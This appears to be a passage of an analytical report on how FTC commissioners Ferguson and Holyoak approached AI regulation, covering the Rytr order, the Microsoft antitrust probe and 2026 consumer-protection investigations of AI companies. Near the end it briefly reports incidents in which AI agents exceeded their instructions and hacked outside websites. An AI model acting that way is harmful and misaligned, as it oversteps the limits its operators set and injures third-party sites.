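Ferguson and Holyoak refused to take part in deliberations at a closed meeting on enforcement cases the day before the AI report came out. Ferguson described the meeting as the end of a "two-week blitz" of barely considered rules, guidance, studies and enforcement matters. Holyoak (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, called it "wholly improper" for an outgoing Commission to, among other things, issue interim findings from unfinished 6(b) studies. By her count, the Commission had voted on more than thirty matters since 1 January, including "three reports for ongoing 6(b) studies".

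Holyoak didn't say whether the AI report was one of the three. She identified only one, a second interim report on pharmacy benefit managers released on 14 January, and noted that the FTC had yet to announce some of the matters she was counting. The surveillance pricing findings and the AI report came out the next day, which would make three. But she described the studies as ongoing, whereas Ferguson wrote that the AI study had concluded, so she may have meant something else.

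Even if she did count it, she and Ferguson had a reason to vote for it. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) complained that the Commission was releasing the second pharmacy report "on its way out the door", but wrote that this alone was not a good enough reason to withhold the information from Congress and the public. He praised the report as "largely empirical" and contrasted it with the first one, which he said had relied on cherry-picked, anonymous comments. Both commissioners voted to release the second report although the study was unfinished. They seem to have cared more about how much solid evidence a report contained than about when it came out, which would also explain why they supported publishing the AI report and objected only to its most speculative chapter.

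## What did the two commissioners want from AI policy, and what did the FTC do under Ferguson?

Ferguson and Holyoak also used their statements to say how the FTC should treat AI generally. Ferguson soon became chairman, which gave him the power to act on his views, and he still held the post in October 2026. Holyoak had left by 22 December 2025, when Ferguson and Mark Meador were the agency's only two members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

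The FTC's record since January 2025 is only rough evidence of what Ferguson wants. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has since left the agency as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. Ferguson has also said that Trump sets AI policy for the federal government.

### Restraint toward AI, vigilance toward big technology companies

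Ferguson wrote in January 2025 that AI could drive economic growth and might be the biggest challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant. He concluded that the FTC must not "charge headlong to regulate AI", because doing so could kill a young technology or push its development to hostile countries. But he said the FTC must also stop the large companies from controlling AI developers "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats".

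Ferguson had made much of the same argument the previous September, in a partial dissent from an FTC report on social media and video streaming companies. He called AI a "much-needed" challenge to the incumbents there too, and warned that hasty regulation would entrench them. He didn't explain how AI would challenge them, but one way is that people may ask ChatGPT a question instead of searching Google.

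In the same dissent he opposed the report's call for a comprehensive federal AI law. He argued that contract, civil rights and consumer credit laws already applied to decisions made by software, and that staff had identified no gap in them. He wanted the government to enforce those laws the same way whether or not AI was involved. He accepted that a comprehensive law might be appropriate one day, but thought it foolish to write one when "neither AI's creators nor its would-be regulators really understand it".

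Ferguson's balance is harder to apply than it looks, because to tell whether a cloud provider is controlling a developer to weaken a competitive threat, the FTC would have to look at how dependent the developer is, what the contract stops it from doing and what the provider stands to gain. Section 5 of the report, which he wanted left out, largely covers these subjects. His own worry is also a prediction about how the partnerships might harm competition. He and FTC staff seem to have disagreed less about the dangers than about how much an official report should say about them without proof.

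### The Rytr case

Ferguson's view of restraint is clearest in the case of Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool that had a feature for writing customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC under Khan accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, and of acting unfairly by offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and that December the Commission approved an order banning the company from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

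Ferguson and Holyoak dissented at both stages. Ferguson argued that the FTC's theory would also condemn makers of pencils, printers or smartphones, since someone could use any of these to create a false advertisement. He objected to treating an AI tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

A year later, with Rytr's agreement, he and Meador set the order aside. They concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not described a violation. Some customers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the FTC had not alleged that anyone published them or that Rytr had reason to know of any deception. The unfairness charge also failed because the FTC had not shown an injury. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and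 that benefits don't outweigh.

Their legal reasoning is fairly convincing, because an agency that bans a product for assisting fraud should be able to show that fraud occurred. But a customer who generates thousands of reviews is probably not writing honest reviews of things they have bought. A more thorough investigation might have found out what happened to the reviews.

The two commissioners quoted Ferguson's Rytr dissent in the new order, so his earlier view clearly shaped their reasoning. They didn't cite his statement on the AI partnerships. They said they had reviewed the case because of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The new order was the agency's first action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson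 and Meador added that the FTC would still pursue companies that used AI to break the law or misled people about what their AI could do.

### The Microsoft investigation

The White House also told the FTC to review investigations begun under Joe Biden and confirm that their legal theories did not unduly burden AI innovation, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. An antitrust investigation of Microsoft that Khan opened in late 2024 was still under way in June 2026.

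FTC officials spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners before they drew up a formal demand for information, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). In March 2025, Nylen, Sisco and Bass reported in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* that the agency was continuing the investigation under Ferguson.

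Most of the questions in the demand were about software licensing. About a third dealt with AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), and they reflected a concern that Microsoft had canceled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. The FTC also asked what Microsoft had spent on training models and obtaining data as far back as 2016. Khan's FTC sent the demand in late 2024, so it chose the focus on AI and Ferguson inherited it.

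Ferguson feared that a large company would hold its AI partner back, whereas the concern about canceled work is that the large company might stop competing with its partner. The partnerships study hints at this when it describes executives at an unnamed company, possibly not Microsoft, who saw no sense in "double-spending" on generative AI. Dropping a duplicate project can also be a sensible way to save money. Customers lose out only if the abandoned models would have been good enough to compete.

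FTC officials also asked Microsoft's rivals about the OpenAI deal, including Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to Holmes in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*.

In early 2026, the FTC sent formal demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg reported that the FTC wanted evidence that Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on other companies' clouds, and information on how it bundles AI and security software into its other products. Rivals also had to answer questions about the cost of entering Microsoft's markets and about competing with companies that add AI to a larger package (Feiner, 2026, *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*).

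Neither Bloomberg nor Feiner mentioned any questions about OpenAI in the 2026 demands. The FTC may have become more interested in whether Microsoft uses its established products to sell its cloud and AI services than in its influence over a partner. That would make sense, since Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to loosen their agreement by then. Microsoft says that its practices promote competition and that some of its products don't work fully on other clouds because of technical differences.

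As of June 2026, the FTC had not brought a complaint. Feiner quoted William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, as saying that this kind of information gathering usually comes early in an investigation. If staff recommend a lawsuit, Ferguson and Meador will vote on it. Meador has called for the agency to make more use of its own power to challenge unfair methods of competition, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. The FTC is looking for that kind of violation at Microsoft, but his general support for using the power is weak evidence of how he would vote in this case.

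The two could also end the investigation quietly. Feiner pointed out that the FTC has no minority commissioners left to object or tell the public. Ferguson and Holyoak's statements on the AI report are a good example of what minority commissioners can contribute.

So far, the investigation is moderate evidence that Ferguson meant what he wrote about vigilance. He kept it going under a president who wanted fewer burdens on AI, and the agency widened it. He has also continued antitrust cases against Amazon and Meta, and appealed after the FTC lost the Meta case. But an investigation commits the agency to much less than a lawsuit, and this one has not yet produced a public decision on any AI partnership.

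### From challengers to incumbents

In January 2025, Ferguson described OpenAI and Anthropic as innovators whom larger companies might try to control. By September 2026, Ferguson was worried about the power of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate the slowdown. Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months.

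A few days later, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted to "insulate their incumbency from challenge". He didn't name Anthropic, and he said this was his personal opinion.

He still thought, as he had in 2024, that regulation tends to protect the leading companies, but those now included AI developers. His suspicion is reasonable, since competitors who agree to slow down may also be agreeing to compete less. But Amodei's warning could still be right, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

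Meanwhile the FTC was investigating the same companies over possible harm to consumers. It confirmed this on 30 September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). The investigation began earlier in the year and also covered METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

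*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The agency asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials could matter a great deal because the FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers. A claim that a product was safe might be easier to challenge than the hacking.

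On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but named only Anthropic. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny.

This investigation is compatible with Ferguson's earlier calls for restraint, since he had always wanted the FTC to enforce existing law against companies that use AI. It is also consistent with his position on Rytr, because the AI companies' own systems did the hacking in the 2026 incidents, whereas any deception involving Rytr would have been by its customers. Ferguson has said that the human operators of "rogue" AI are responsible for it, according to Bolt (2026), *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies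 About ‘Rogue’ AI*, an article for the conservative site Townhall.

His other new job is harder to reconcile with what he wrote in 2024. In October 2026 Trump named him one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Within days the group announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix security incidents, according to Curi. That may well be a sensible rule, but in 2024 Ferguson wanted officials to rely on existing laws and leave any new ones to legislators.

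Ferguson has also changed how he talks about safety. In 2024 he dismissed companies' AI safety groups as little more than "rebranded" diversity bureaucracies, and blamed them for Google's Gemini producing pictures of Nazi soldiers as people of color. In 2026, according to Curi, he agreed with other officials that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. But he was writing about political bias in 2024, whereas the later concern was software breaking into websites.

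### Holyoak's question about free speech

Like Ferguson, Holyoak wanted the FTC to act cautiously on AI, and she saw studies as a way for the agency to understand the market first. She also wondered whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers might contain terms or design requirements meant to change consumer products "in ways that restrict free speech". For instance, a contract could require a developer to make its chatbot refuse certain political topics. The partnerships study had not covered this question. Holyoak said it "may be of future interest" and did not claim to have found such a contract.

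She gave three reasons for asking. FTC staff had noted that companies may use generative AI where users can't see it, such as in content moderation systems on digital platforms. Some cloud providers had, in her view, shown they were willing to engage in "lopsided censorship". And some cloud providers and AI developers had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or use AI.

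These are reasons to investigate, but they are weak evidence that an investigation would find anything. Her evidence for the censorship claim included a report from Republican Senator Ted Cruz's office on how online companies used their terms of service against conservatives. A promise to the government also differs from a clause in a contract between two companies. Still, the basic idea is plausible, because a developer that can't easily leave its cloud provider might accept restrictions it would otherwise refuse.

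That would connect her question to competition. In 2024 Ferguson had agreed with Khan that weak competition contributes to online censorship, but he doubted that antitrust enforcement alone would solve the problem. He argued that doubling or tripling the number of executives who decide what people can post would change little if they all faced the same political and social pressures.

Under Ferguson, the FTC has investigated alleged bias against conservatives, which Bloomberg described as a White House priority. Bloomberg didn't report whether any of those investigations examined contracts between cloud providers and AI developers, so they can't be counted as an answer to Holyoak's question. The FTC could begin to answer it without issuing new orders, because it had already collected the agreements for the partnerships study.
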